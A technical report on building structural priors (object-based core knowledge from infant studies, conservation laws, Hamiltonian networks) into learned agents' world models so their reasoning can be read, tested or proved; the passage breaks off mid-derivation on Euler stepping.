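# Building core knowledge and physical constraints into learned agents so that their reasoning can be checked

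## What built-in structure is and what makes reasoning checkable

A learned agent is a computer system that takes in observations, such as camera images, and chooses actions, and whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its designers can let it organise its experience in whatever way lowers its training error, or they can fix part of that organisation before training. For example, they can build in a division of the scene into objects, a law of physics that every prediction has to obey, or a model of what other agents want. Such a built-in assumption about how the world is organised is called a *structural prior*.

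Many structural priors come from physics and engineering. Others come from developmental psychology, where the *core knowledge* hypothesis holds that humans and some other animals start life with a few specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues cite that research in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) when they argue that human-like intelligence needs a built-in bias towards learning about entities and relations.

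*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to add prior knowledge to learning systems, gives several motives for doing so: too little data, outputs that break natural laws or safety rules, and a growing demand for models that people can interpret. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes interpretability as a side effect in the survey's scheme. Whether adding prior knowledge makes an agent easier to interpret depends on what structure the designer chose and where in the agent it sits.

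### The parts of an agent

A robot trying to catch a falling ball receives a grid of pixels from its camera many times a second. A perception module, or encoder, turns the recent pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, that summarizes the situation. The *world model* takes the latent state and a possible action and predicts the next latent state. A planner uses the world model to predict the outcomes of several action sequences, compares those outcomes and picks a sequence. Many systems also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into a picture so that the predicted picture can be compared with the real one during training.

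*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes an agent that never observes the full state of the world, only a history h of observations and actions. The encoder computes a latent state z = φ(h), and the world model gives a probability p(z′ | z, a) for the next latent state z′ after action a. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) studies systems in which a controller picks actions directly from the camera image, while the world model runs alongside it to forecast hazards. In an agent that plans, however, every outcome the planner compares is computed from the latent state by the world model, so a person checking the agent's reasoning has to examine both.

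### Why an ordinary latent state is unreadable

Training scores the latent state only by the predictions it supports, so it doesn't reward a model for using a single latent number to represent a physical quantity such as the height of a ball. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to distributed representations, since a neural network usually spreads each feature of the world over many latent numbers, and each number carries a bit of several features.

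More training does not fix this, and a short argument shows why. Suppose a model predicts well with latent state z. Pick any reversible scrambling T and store T(z) instead. The new encoder applies T as its last step. The new world model undoes T, computes the next state as before, and applies T again. The new decoder undoes T before it draws the picture. Every T meets its inverse and cancels:

dec′ ∘ dyn′ ∘ enc′ = (dec ∘ T⁻¹) ∘ (T ∘ dyn ∘ T⁻¹) ∘ (T ∘ enc) = dec ∘ dyn ∘ enc

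(The symbol ∘ means "applied after".) The two models produce identical pictures, so no amount of prediction data can distinguish the tidy code from the scrambled one. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, analyses the same non-uniqueness, and *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that, in practice, a physically meaningful readout matters more than giving every latent number a physical name.

Some learned representations scramble the world's true variables less than others. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that learns by predicting future latent states instead of future pixels. Under certain assumptions about the true variables, the method recovers them up to a linear map, so each stored number is a weighted sum of the true ones. A researcher can undo this mixing with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted afterwards to extract a known quantity. *DSReg* (2026) aims for a closer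 match, in which each latent number corresponds to one true variable and only the order and signs may differ.

The quantity may also be hard to extract. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look the same but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained world models on the recordings, froze them and fitted linear probes, which score 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for guessing the average every time. In one camera-only set-up, the probe for the object's position scored 0.05 when the model had been trained to predict only the next step, and 0.90 when the same design had been trained to predict 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Weakening one training term raised the next-step model's score to 0.85, so a training choice unrelated to physics can determine whether a linear probe can recover position.

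A low image error does not show whether a model has the physical state right. Mao and colleagues point out that two images can match almost pixel for pixel while the physical states behind them differ widely. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) makes the same point about predictive accuracy in general.

### Where structure can enter

Any finite set of observations fits many explanations. For example, five measured heights of a falling ball lie on a parabola, but also on infinitely many wigglier curves that differ between the measurements. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some of these explanations over others that fit equally well. Every learner has one, even if nobody chose it. Battaglia and colleagues find it in standard components of neural networks. A fully connected layer lets every input affect every output, so it has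 very few assumptions built in. A convolutional layer, the usual component for images, has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. Optimisation methods and penalties on large weights also introduce bias. A structural prior is a bias that somebody can state as a claim about the world.

Designers have five main places to put one.

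| Place | An example with a falling ball | What holds after training |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | The agent receives measured heights instead of pixels | The agent can use only what the format contains |
| Architecture | The network has a velocity entry and a fixed layer that subtracts 9.8 m/s from it every second | The rule cannot fail |
| Training loss | Training adds a penalty when predicted motion departs from 9.8 m/s² | The rule tends to hold, without a guarantee |
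| Hypothesis language | The learner searches only among short formulas | A person can read the formula it finds |
| Output check | A filter rejects any forecast in which a dropped ball rises | The rule holds for the forecasts that pass |

Von Rueden and colleagues use a slightly different division. They group architecture and hypothesis language as the "hypothesis set", which is the set of answers the learner can reach, and they count simulated training data as another way to add prior knowledge.

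A *hard constraint* is a rule that the model's architecture makes impossible to break. A *soft constraint* is a rule that the model can break, though the loss penalizes it for doing so during training. *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* (2024) attributes this difference to the fact that the architecture is still there when the model is in use, whereas the penalty disappears when training ends.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, compared the two on a climate problem, in which a network predicts how clouds and convection redistribute heat and water while four quantities, energy and mass among them, have to balance. For the soft version they trained on the loss

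L = α · P + (1 − α) · MSE

where MSE is the ordinary mean squared prediction error, P is the mean squared *residual* (the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the balance equations) and α sets the exchange rate. As they raised α, the balances improved and the predictions got worse. For the hard version they let the network predict all the outputs except four and had fixed layers compute those four from the balance equations. The hard version violated the balances by about a billionth of a percent, which is rounding error, and its prediction error stayed within 3% of the best unconstrained network's.

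The hard constraint therefore had little downside. But Beucler and colleagues also warn that a network that obeys conservation laws may still do badly far outside its training data, for instance in the tropics of a warmer climate. A guarantee covers only the rule that the designer built in. In the falling-ball example, a model could predict that a ball released at 10 m will hang in the air forever and still conserve energy, because the ball's height would never change and its speed would stay at zero.

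### Reading, testing and proving

In this report, reasoning is "checkable" if a person can do at least one of three things with the state or rule behind it: read it, test its consequences against data, or prove a property of it.

Reading the model's contents is the most direct way to check its reasoning. If one latent number is height in metres, an engineer can check it with a tape measure. If the world model is a formula, the engineer can see whether it includes gravity. Huang's system allows this only in part, because it predicts the next state by adding a neural network's correction to a short symbolic law. An engineer can read the law, but that doesn't show what the correction does, and Huang grants that prediction error alone cannot determine how much each part contributes to the prediction. He also cautions against automatically treating the equations as physical laws.

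A model can be tested by its outputs, without inspecting its internals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets in orbit. It predicted positions almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. This should be easy for a model that tracks masses, distances and velocities, because force follows from them by a simple formula, but the transformer's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that described its outputs, they got a different and meaningless law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems, while a comparison model given the true state yielded Newton's law every time. The test shows how the network extrapolates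 to a new task, but it does not establish that Newtonian quantities are absent from the network's internal numbers, and like any test it covers only the cases tried.

A proof covers every case in a stated range. Algebra is enough to prove that Beucler's fixed layers satisfy the balances for any input. For controllers, engineers use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could get to from a given set of starting points. Peper and colleagues note that this analysis gives no physical guarantee when the latent numbers have no physical meaning. For example, a proof that the seventeenth number stays below 3 doesn't show whether the car stays in its lane. Mao and colleagues argue that with a readable position and velocity, a safety monitor could detect a predicted move into an occupied lane and step in. Even then, the proof applies only to the model. Peper and colleagues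 list the gap between the world model and the real world as an open problem, so engineers still need tests to back up the proof.

These checks cannot be ranked so that passing one guarantees passing those below it. Beucler's network provably balances energy although nobody can read the network, and a perfectly legible formula can be false.

### Structure put in and structure found afterwards

Researchers can try to check a network's reasoning without building in any structure. Much interpretability research looks in a trained network for structure that training happened to produce, using probes like those of Tan and colleagues. But the information a probe extracts may not be information the network relies on. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the state can be recovered from the same network, a standard probe cannot show which one the network uses.

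A designer starts from a better position, having decided beforehand which entry is the height, but the problem remains. In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, extra training targets made an object's drag almost perfectly readable, yet the model forecast longer glides for objects with more drag, which is backwards. A readable description is *faithful* only if it states what actually determines the agent's decision, and labelling a number does not ensure that. The designer does gain a definite claim about where to look, which later tests can confirm or refute.

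### Physical interpretability, defined

Peper and colleagues give a formal definition that applies whether the structure was designed or discovered. They write a world model as three steps, dec ∘ dyn ∘ enc: encode the observation into a latent state z, advance it one step with dyn, and decode the result into the next observation. (The paper goes on to propose four design principles and to try them on two simulated control tasks.) The model is physically interpretable if a function v exists, the readout, such that

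1. v turns each latent state z into the physical state, meaning the smallest set of variables that fully describes the environment; and
2. v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) for every latent state z, where dyn_phys is the true physics.

The state condition requires that the true situation be recoverable from the latent numbers, though each number need not have a meaning by itself. The motion condition requires that two ways of predicting the next physical state agree. In the first, the model advances its latent state and a person then reads off the physical state. In the second, the person reads off the physical state first and uses real physics to work out what comes next.

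The motion condition alone would be too easy to satisfy. A readout that returned "lying still on the floor" for every latent state would pass, because a ball lying still on the floor stays there.

Now take a ball at rest at a height of 10 m, with gravity at 9.8 m/s² and a time step of 0.1 s. The physical state is a pair, height h and upward velocity w. In free fall the next pair is

h′ = h + 0.1w − 0.049

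w′ = w − 0.98

where 0.049 is ½ × 9.8 × 0.1². From (10, 0) the ball should go to (9.951, −0.98), which is 4.9 cm lower and moving down at 0.98 m/s.

Here is a model that satisfies the definition although neither of its numbers is a height or a velocity. From a short run of photographs its encoder computes a = h + w and b = h − w, so the ball at rest becomes (10, 10). Its world model is

a′ = 1.05a − 0.05b − 1.029

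b′ = 0.05a + 0.95b + 0.931

which gives (8.971, 10.931). Those numbers look like nothing in particular. But the readout "half the sum, half the difference" turns them into (9.951, −0.98), exactly what physics requires, and the same holds from any other starting point in free fall.

A second model stores only the height, which it takes from a single photograph. All its training videos show balls dropped from rest at 10 m. In those videos the height determines the speed, since a ball at 8 m has always fallen 2 m, so the model can learn to predict every next picture perfectly. It predicts a next height of 9.951 m for a ball just released at 10 m. A ball passing 10 m on the way up at 0.98 m/s produces the same photograph and therefore the same latent state, so the model again predicts 9.951 m, when the true next height is 10.049 m. If one pixel covers 10 cm, the predicted ball is about one pixel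 out of place, which barely changes an error score averaged over the whole image. But no readout can return a velocity of 0 for one ball and 0.98 m/s for the other from the same number, so the state condition fails. After a full second the dropped ball is at 5.10 m and the rising one at 6.08 m, so a robot that planned its catch of the rising ball from that photograph would hold its hand almost a metre too low.

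The hovering ball violates the other condition. Suppose a model stores height and velocity correctly but copies them forward unchanged. Its next picture is off by half a pixel, and the readout after its step is (10, 0) instead of the physically correct (9.951, −0.98).

Whether a model meets the definition also depends on the range of situations. The second model meets both conditions if the only situations are balls dropped from 10 m, because a readout can then compute speed from height. A claim that a model is physically interpretable therefore has to state which situations it covers. The definition also requires exact equality, which a trained network will rarely achieve, and it requires only that a readout exist, even if it is complicated or nobody has found it. Mao and colleagues use a more practical version in which certain latent entries are themselves the physical variables, and they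 measure the average squared distance from the true state instead of requiring an exact match.

The definition also does not cover the planner. Kim distinguishes a latent state that is sufficient for prediction from one that is sufficient for control, and shows that the first does not imply the second, because a state can support accurate forecasts and still lack a distinction that affects the reward. An agent could meet both conditions for the ball and still choose its catch using some other number in its latent state.

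## Core knowledge in infants: the findings and the dispute over them

Physics provides a list of the quantities that a readable latent state should contain for a falling ball, but nobody has such a list for a robot in a kitchen. Research on core knowledge offers a candidate, since it investigates which kinds of things human infants represent before anyone teaches them.

### Six systems

The hypothesis comes mainly from the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose list of core systems has grown from four to six. Spelke (2000) named systems for objects, persons, places and numerosities (the sizes of sets). Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, reworded the four slightly and proposed a possible fifth, for telling members of one's own social group from outsiders. The book *What Babies Know* (2022) lists six. It adds a separate system for the shapes of things, and its social system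 centres on people who share attention and emotion rather than on group membership. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) summarises the evidence, including evidence of much that infants do not know.

| System | What it represents | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solid bodies that persist and move continuously | Infants keep track of about three at once |
| Places | Distances and directions in the surrounding layout | Disoriented toddlers go by the shape of a room and ignore a brightly coloured wall |
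| Number | The approximate size of a set | Newborns can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
| Forms | The typical shapes of kinds of thing, such as plants | Little studied so far |
| Agents | Beings that act efficiently towards goals | Three-month-olds don't assume that a reach aims at an object and not at a place |
| Social beings | Individuals who share experiences and form bonds | Newborns attend as much to a sheep's direct gaze as to a human's |

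According to Spelke, all six systems share the same properties. Each handles only its own kind of entity. Each is evolutionarily old, so other animals have it too, and it works early in infancy and stays the same into adulthood. It also runs automatically and unconsciously, whatever the person believes. She places the systems between perception and belief because they operate without effort, as vision does, but concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched box.

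She argues that these properties go together because a system inherited from a remote ancestor has to serve descendants in very different habitats, so its content has to be abstract, and abstract content stays useful at every age. This makes it plausible that the properties occur together, but each still needs its own evidence, and there is far more evidence for the object system than for the other systems.

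Four principles describe what infants expect of objects:

- **Cohesion:** an object moves as a connected, bounded whole.
- **Continuity:** it moves along a connected path and doesn't jump from place to place.
- **Solidity:** two objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time.
- **Contact:** one inanimate object can set another moving only by touching it.

Spelke and Kinzler list only three principles, because their version of continuity requires an object's path to be unobstructed as well as connected, which covers solidity. They also exempted agents from these principles. By 2024 Spelke had partly reversed this exemption, holding that agents cannot walk through walls or teleport either, though they can start moving by themselves.

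### How to test someone who cannot talk

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about eight months don't search for a toy once it is out of sight, and concluded that they cannot represent hidden objects. The violation-of-expectation method measures looking instead of searching. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. An infant sits facing a small stage. Observers who cannot see the stage record how long the infant looks at it.
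2. The experimenter repeats one event until the infant's looking time has fallen well below its starting level, often to half. This is habituation.
3. The experimenter changes the scene and shows two test events in turn. One is possible, and the other breaks a physical principle. In other respects they are as alike as the experimenter can make them.
4. The researchers average looking times over the group. Longer looking at the impossible event counts as evidence that the infants expected something else.
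5. A control group sees the same motions in a scene where neither is impossible. If those infants show the same preference, the impossibility did not cause it.

Experiments with infants often hide the crucial event behind a screen to test what infants infer about it. Spelke (1994) proposed that creatures know something when they systematically use it to infer what they cannot perceive. In an early study that she describes, one object moved behind a screen and a second one then came out at the other side. With the screen gone, infants looked longer if the first object stopped short of the second than if the two collided. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) explain in *Object individuation in young infants* that researchers use such events to find out whether infants realise that a hidden object still exists, keeps its properties and obeys the same physical regularities as a visible one.

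The best-known experiment of this kind is the rotating screen. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) habituated five-month-olds to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They then stood a box behind it. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box stood. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. Because this event repeated the swing they had habituated to, an infant who had forgotten the box and liked novelty should have looked longer at the shortened swing.

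*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reports a similar test on younger children. The 4½-month-olds looked longer at the impossible event, as did the 3½-month-olds who had habituated quickly.

Karen Wynn applied the method to number in *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992). Five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage. A screen came up to hide it, and the infants watched a hand place a second doll behind the screen and come away empty. When the screen dropped, the infants saw either one doll or two, and they looked longer when there was only one. Other infants started with two dolls and saw the hand take one away, and they looked longer when two remained. In a further test, the 1 + 1 sequence ended with either two dolls or three, and infants looked longer at three, so they were not merely expecting the number to change.

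Researchers have also used looking times to study what infants expect of agents. In an experiment that Spelke reports, three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier to an object that lit up at its touch. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the hand still took the detour than if it went straight to the object. The effect disappeared when the object lit up without contact. In another experiment, ten-month-olds saw an agent put more effort into reaching one target than another. When both became equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the agent went to the one it had put less effort into reaching.

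### Limits that the theory predicts

The failures matter as much as the successes, because a single system should fail in the same ways at every age and in every species that has it. One such signature is infants' limit of about three objects. According to Spelke and Kinzler, monkeys have a limit of four, and adults can follow three or four separately moving objects as long as the objects stay cohesive and move continuously.

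Infants also make limited use of what objects look like. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out alternately from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. As Spelke points out, they had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe but did not use it to count the objects. With two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did expect two objects, since a single one could not have crossed the gap unseen. Spelke (2013) says that young infants have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand, which fall outside the system.

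The number system has a different limit, which a little algebra explains. Suppose the mind registers a set of n things as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, with a typical error of w × n. How easily an infant can tell n from m then depends on the gap between them divided by their combined error:

d = |n − m| / (w√(n² + m²))

Doubling both numbers doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so d stays the same and only the ratio matters. Telling 8 from 16 is as hard as telling 16 from 32 (d = 0.45/w for both), while telling 8 from 12 is harder (d = 0.28/w). Newborns can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 3 to 1, and six-month-olds 2 to 1. Spelke and Kinzler put adults at between 1.15 and 1.3 to 1, depending on the task. It is unclear whether the error belongs to the number system itself. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) allows that it may come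 from the perceptual systems that feed the number system.

The brain responds differently to very small sets than to larger ones. When adults watched arrays of one to three dots, brain signals recorded at the scalp grew with the number of dots but did not react to a change in number. With arrays of 8 to 24 dots, the signals reacted to a change in number but did not grow with the number of dots. Spelke reports the same pattern in infants, and takes it to mean that people attend to a few things as individuals and to many things as one set. On that reading, Wynn's doll experiment is mainly evidence about object tracking, because an infant who keeps track of two hidden dolls will be surprised to find one, without doing any arithmetic. Better evidence for arithmetic comes from nine-month-olds who saw ten objects go behind a screen and five come out. They looked longer if they then saw ten objects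 behind the screen than if they saw five.

### What longer looking means

Infants don't always prefer what is new. They may want to see an event again if they have not finished processing it. This is a problem for the rotating-screen experiment because the impossible event repeats the screen movement the infants have already seen, so a preference for the familiar predicts the same result as knowledge of hidden objects.

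In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested whether infants' looking times depend on an event's impossibility or on its novelty and familiarity. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a 120-degree swing up to a block, or a full swing apparently through a block. Every infant then saw all three, plus a 120-degree swing with no block. If impossibility attracts attention, infants should look long at the swing through the block regardless of which event they had watched before. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that novelty and familiarity determined the looking times instead.

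Wynn's result has the same weakness. The wrong answers, one doll for 1 + 1 and two dolls for 2 − 1, match what the infants saw at the start. In *How Infants Process Addition and Subtraction Events*, Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks (2002) argued that a preference for the familiar display, together with a preference for more objects, explains the data.

Other researchers answered the familiarity objection by skipping habituation and showing four-month-olds only the test events. The infants still looked longer when a wide object vanished completely behind a narrow screen. This seems to me a strong reply for studies of hidden objects in general, though it doesn't answer the objection to the rotating-screen experiment.

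Adolph and Schmuckler (2024), in *What we don't know about what babies know*, object to using total looking time as a measure. It reduces everything an infant does to one number, and researchers have accepted both longer and shorter looking at new things as proof that infants can tell them from familiar ones. Infants' faces often show no surprise at the events that are supposed to surprise them. The method also yields only group averages, which can hide the cause of an effect. For example, four-month-olds as a group perceive a rod whose middle is hidden behind a box as one connected thing if its visible ends move together. Later eye-tracking showed that the infants who perceived it this way had looked at the moving ends, while the others had looked at the box or the background.

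Spelke replies that the findings on objects don't rest on looking alone, because experiments on infants' reaching and on newborn animals that can already walk agree with them. She also denies that she reads too much into the data, since the infants she describes cannot tell a duck from a shoe when they keep track of objects.

Searching by hand gives less clear results than looking does. Moore and Meltzoff (1999), in *New findings on object permanence*, tested infants of 10, 12 and 14 months and found that they could retrieve an object that a screen had moved over at an earlier age than one that had moved under the screen. They inferred that infants don't acquire object permanence all at once. An infant who looks longer at an impossible event but cannot yet use the same knowledge to search resembles a network from which a probe can extract a quantity that the network's actions don't depend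 on. Failure to search doesn't prove ignorance, since a baby may know where a toy is but lack the skill to get it.

### Replications

The evidence for Wynn's result is mixed. *Can Young Infants Add and Subtract?* (Wakeley et al., 2000) failed to reproduce it, but *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou et al., 2017), a meta-analysis, found an overall effect in the same direction as Wynn's. The meta-analysis supports the result more than it supports any explanation of it, because pooling studies with the same confound does not remove the confound.

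A finding about social evaluation has held up less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants one puppet helping a climber up a hill and another pushing it down. They reported that 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds preferred the helper. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the study across 37 laboratories. The analysis included 567 infants, and about 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper, which is no better than chance. Spelke had already questioned the usual interpretation, suggesting that infants might reach for the helper because it made something interesting happen. The failed replication weakens the case for early moral judgement but does not affect the evidence about infants' knowledge of objects.

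### Innate, or learned early?

Even if four-month-olds do expect hidden objects to persist, they have had four months to learn it. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) make this point in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* They also argue that experience starts before birth, so even an ability present in a newborn needs a developmental explanation. If an animal reared without some experience still develops an ability, the experience is probably not directly necessary for it, but this does not show that the ability is innate.

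Spelke answers that nobody could meet this standard, because no experiment on a living animal can remove every source of stimulation. She calls a system innate if it works at the infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to, so part of the dispute is about what "innate" means. She suggests that spontaneous activity in the fetal brain might simulate moving objects and prepare the infant to see them, much as waves of activity in the eyes of fetal mice resemble the motion the animals will later see when they walk. She would still call the resulting system innate, but Moore and Lewkowicz would object that calling it innate discourages people from studying this kind of development.

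Newborn chicks allow a more controlled test than babies do. They can see and walk soon after hatching, and they imprint on the first moving thing they see and follow it. An experimenter can therefore control everything a chick has ever seen and then observe where it looks for a hidden companion. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Justin Wood, Tomer Ullman and colleagues raised chicks in chambers with virtual objects on display screens. Some chicks never saw one object hide another but still passed tests of object permanence. Others saw objects that teleported whenever they were out of view. After thousands of these events and no normal ones, these chicks still searched as if objects moved continuously.

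This is hard to explain as learning from visual experience after hatching, because a learner that only fits its data should have learned that objects teleport. But the result concerns one principle in one species, and chicks are far more mature at hatching than human babies are at birth.

Newborn chicks raised with a single object can recognise it from viewpoints they have never seen. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023) rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine and trained transformers on images recorded by an agent moving around inside. The networks solved the same recognition task. An empiricist can fairly conclude that general learning is enough for this skill. A nativist can point out that the training method treated images close together in time as views of the same thing, which is a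 small assumption about continuity.

### Whether the systems are separate, fixed and sufficient

Kaicher and colleagues (2024), in *Is core knowledge a natural subdivision of infant cognition?*, question which abilities belong on the list of core knowledge. Infants also sort continuous sounds into categories, link words and gestures to things, and pick up abstract patterns such as ABA in strings of syllables. The paper asks why these abilities are left out when, like core knowledge, they are early, automatic and shared with other animals. Spelke answers that they help a mind process information of any kind, whereas core systems supply knowledge about a particular kind of thing. The distinction is useful to a designer, who can build in a better learning procedure without building in any claim about the world.

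In *Not all core knowledge systems are created equal*, Liu and Xu (2024) challenge the claim that core knowledge never changes. They showed adults and preschoolers a few violations of core principles, such as a ball passing through a wall, and then asked them to predict new events. Both groups became more likely to predict further violations. They gave up principles about agents more readily than principles about objects, and often tried to explain the physical violations away, for instance by supposing there was a gap beside the wall. Spelke holds that only the participants' explicit beliefs changed and the core system did not. Liu and Xu suggest testing this by putting people under mental load and seeing whether they return to their old predictions.

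Another question is how people get from these systems to mathematics or science. Susan Carey accepts core knowledge but argues, in *The role of language in transcending core knowledge* (2024), that it is a form of perception whose representations work like pictures or maps. An infant's memory of three boxes contains a symbol for each box but none for "three", just as a picture of a table without a dog contains no symbol for "not". Infants can learn that the syllables in a short string are all the same, but they fail with strings of five or six, which suggests that they never isolated the ideas "all" and "same".

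Carey thinks language supplies what is missing. Children first learn a set of words as placeholders, knowing how the words relate to one another but not what they mean, and fill in the meanings later. In the standard example, a child can recite "one, two, three, four" long before grasping that each word stands for an exact quantity one larger than the last. Progress is slow even with common words, and fewer than half of three-year-olds have mastered the relational meaning of "same" and "different". Spelke agrees that language matters but rejects the sharp division between pictures and propositions, because she thinks core systems simulate events by running something like a program.

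Carey's distinction matters in practice for checking an agent's reasoning. A model that keeps a separate entry for each of three boxes can behave correctly with three boxes without having any entry that a person could read as "three".

### How the theory entered AI

The program Spelke has in mind is a physics engine, the part of a video game that computes where things will be a moment later. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that infants reason about the physical world this way, which turned a psychological hypothesis into something an engineer could try to build. The engine can run forwards to predict where a hidden object will be, or backwards, using probability theory, to infer properties such as weight from how things move.

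In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued to AI researchers that machines should build causal models of the world instead of only recognising patterns, and that the "start-up software" for learning should include intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Their argument doesn't require these abilities to be innate, because a child who acquires them in the first months can still use them for all later learning.

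François Chollet used the theory for a different purpose. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which means that a fair test has to state what knowledge it takes for granted. For his own test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids called ARC, he listed four groups of priors and drew on Spelke's work for them:

- objects, which cohere, persist and influence one another through contact;
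- goal-directedness;
- numbers and counting, including simple arithmetic with small numbers;
- basic geometry and topology, such as lines, symmetry, and being inside or outside a shape.

Chollet's list differs from what infants know. It includes counting, which is exact, but on Spelke's account the core number system does not support exact enumeration. It also omits navigation through places and knowledge of social partners. Chollet needed knowledge that human test-takers could be relied on to share, and older children and adults share much that newborns lack.

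An engineer who builds in a prior depends even less on the theory being true. Solidity is a sound assumption for a warehouse robot because boxes don't pass through shelves, and it would be just as sound if babies had to learn it. The principle has to hold for the things the agent will meet, the designer has to be able to state it precisely enough to build or test, and it has to improve learning or make the agent easier to check. Spelke and Kinzler say that core principles are accurate at the scales at which people and animals act, but fail at the smallest and largest scales. They can also fail in the warehouse, where a model that has to treat every moving patch as a solid, lasting object will mistake a shadow for an obstacle.

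The evidence from infants cannot show how to make an agent's reasoning readable. According to Spelke, core knowledge is wholly unconscious, and people can discover its properties only by experiment. Psychologists learn what infants expect by showing them events and measuring their responses, much as an engineer would test a network without looking inside it. A machine could match an infant's competence exactly and still be unreadable, unless its designer also decides which part of the latent state represents each object.

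## Conservation laws and symmetries fixed in the form of the network

Researchers who study infants describe continuity and solidity in words, which a designer has to turn into something a network can compute. Some principles of physics already come as equations. Two kinds are easy to build into a network's architecture: conservation laws, such as the rule that an isolated system keeps its total energy, and symmetries, such as the fact that a collision unfolds the same way whichever direction a robot faces.

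### One number that generates the motion

The state of a frictionless mass on a spring consists of its position q and momentum p (mass times velocity). An ordinary network takes q and p and outputs their rates of change, and a computer forecasts the motion by adding up many small changes. No constraint links the two outputs, so small errors can steadily add energy to the predicted motion or remove it.

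Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, changed what the network outputs. Their network returns a single number H(q, p), named after the Hamiltonian, the function physicists use for a system's total energy. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here ∂H/∂p is the rate at which H changes when p changes and q stays fixed. Ordinary deep-learning software can calculate these derivatives automatically. To see how H itself changes during the motion, apply the chain rule and substitute the two equations:

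dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This argument holds for any weights, so a network with random weights conserves its H as exactly as a trained one does. Conservation is therefore a hard constraint. Training only has to make the predicted rates match the measured ones, which requires no energy labels.

With mass and stiffness both equal to 1, the true energy is H = ½p² + ½q², and Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. A mass released from rest at q = 1 follows q = cos t and p = −sin t. Its state travels round a circle in the plane of q and p, and H stays at ½.

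Greydanus and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 25 noisy recordings of such a spring. The two fitted the test data equally well. But when each network forecast a whole trajectory from one starting state, the ordinary network's mean squared energy error was about 450 times larger.

They also trained a version on images of a pendulum, in which an encoder compressed two successive frames into two latent numbers. Hamilton's equations don't determine which of the two is the position, because they keep their form if p replaces q and −q replaces p. So the researchers added a training term that pushed one number towards the frame-to-frame change in the other. The model conserves its H exactly in continuous time, but the added term is a soft constraint, so the two numbers match position and momentum only roughly. The researchers also used the learned H to ask what would happen if the pendulum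 had more energy, by moving the latent state in the direction that raises H.

A Lagrangian network outputs a different number, L, which for a simple mechanical system is kinetic minus potential energy. It takes velocities v instead of momenta, and the motion follows from d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q. For the spring, L = ½v² − ½q², which gives dv/dt = −q as before. Using velocities suits a robot whose sensors measure velocity but whose masses are unknown. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) treats the two designs as sharing the same built-in assumptions.

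### What happens when time moves in steps

The proof that H stays constant assumes continuous time, whereas a computer advances in steps. The simplest stepping rule, explicit Euler, multiplies each rate by the length of the step and adds the result. For the spring with a step of 0.1, it gives

q′ = q + 0.1p

p′ = p − 0.1q

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

q′² + p′² = 1.01(q² + p²)

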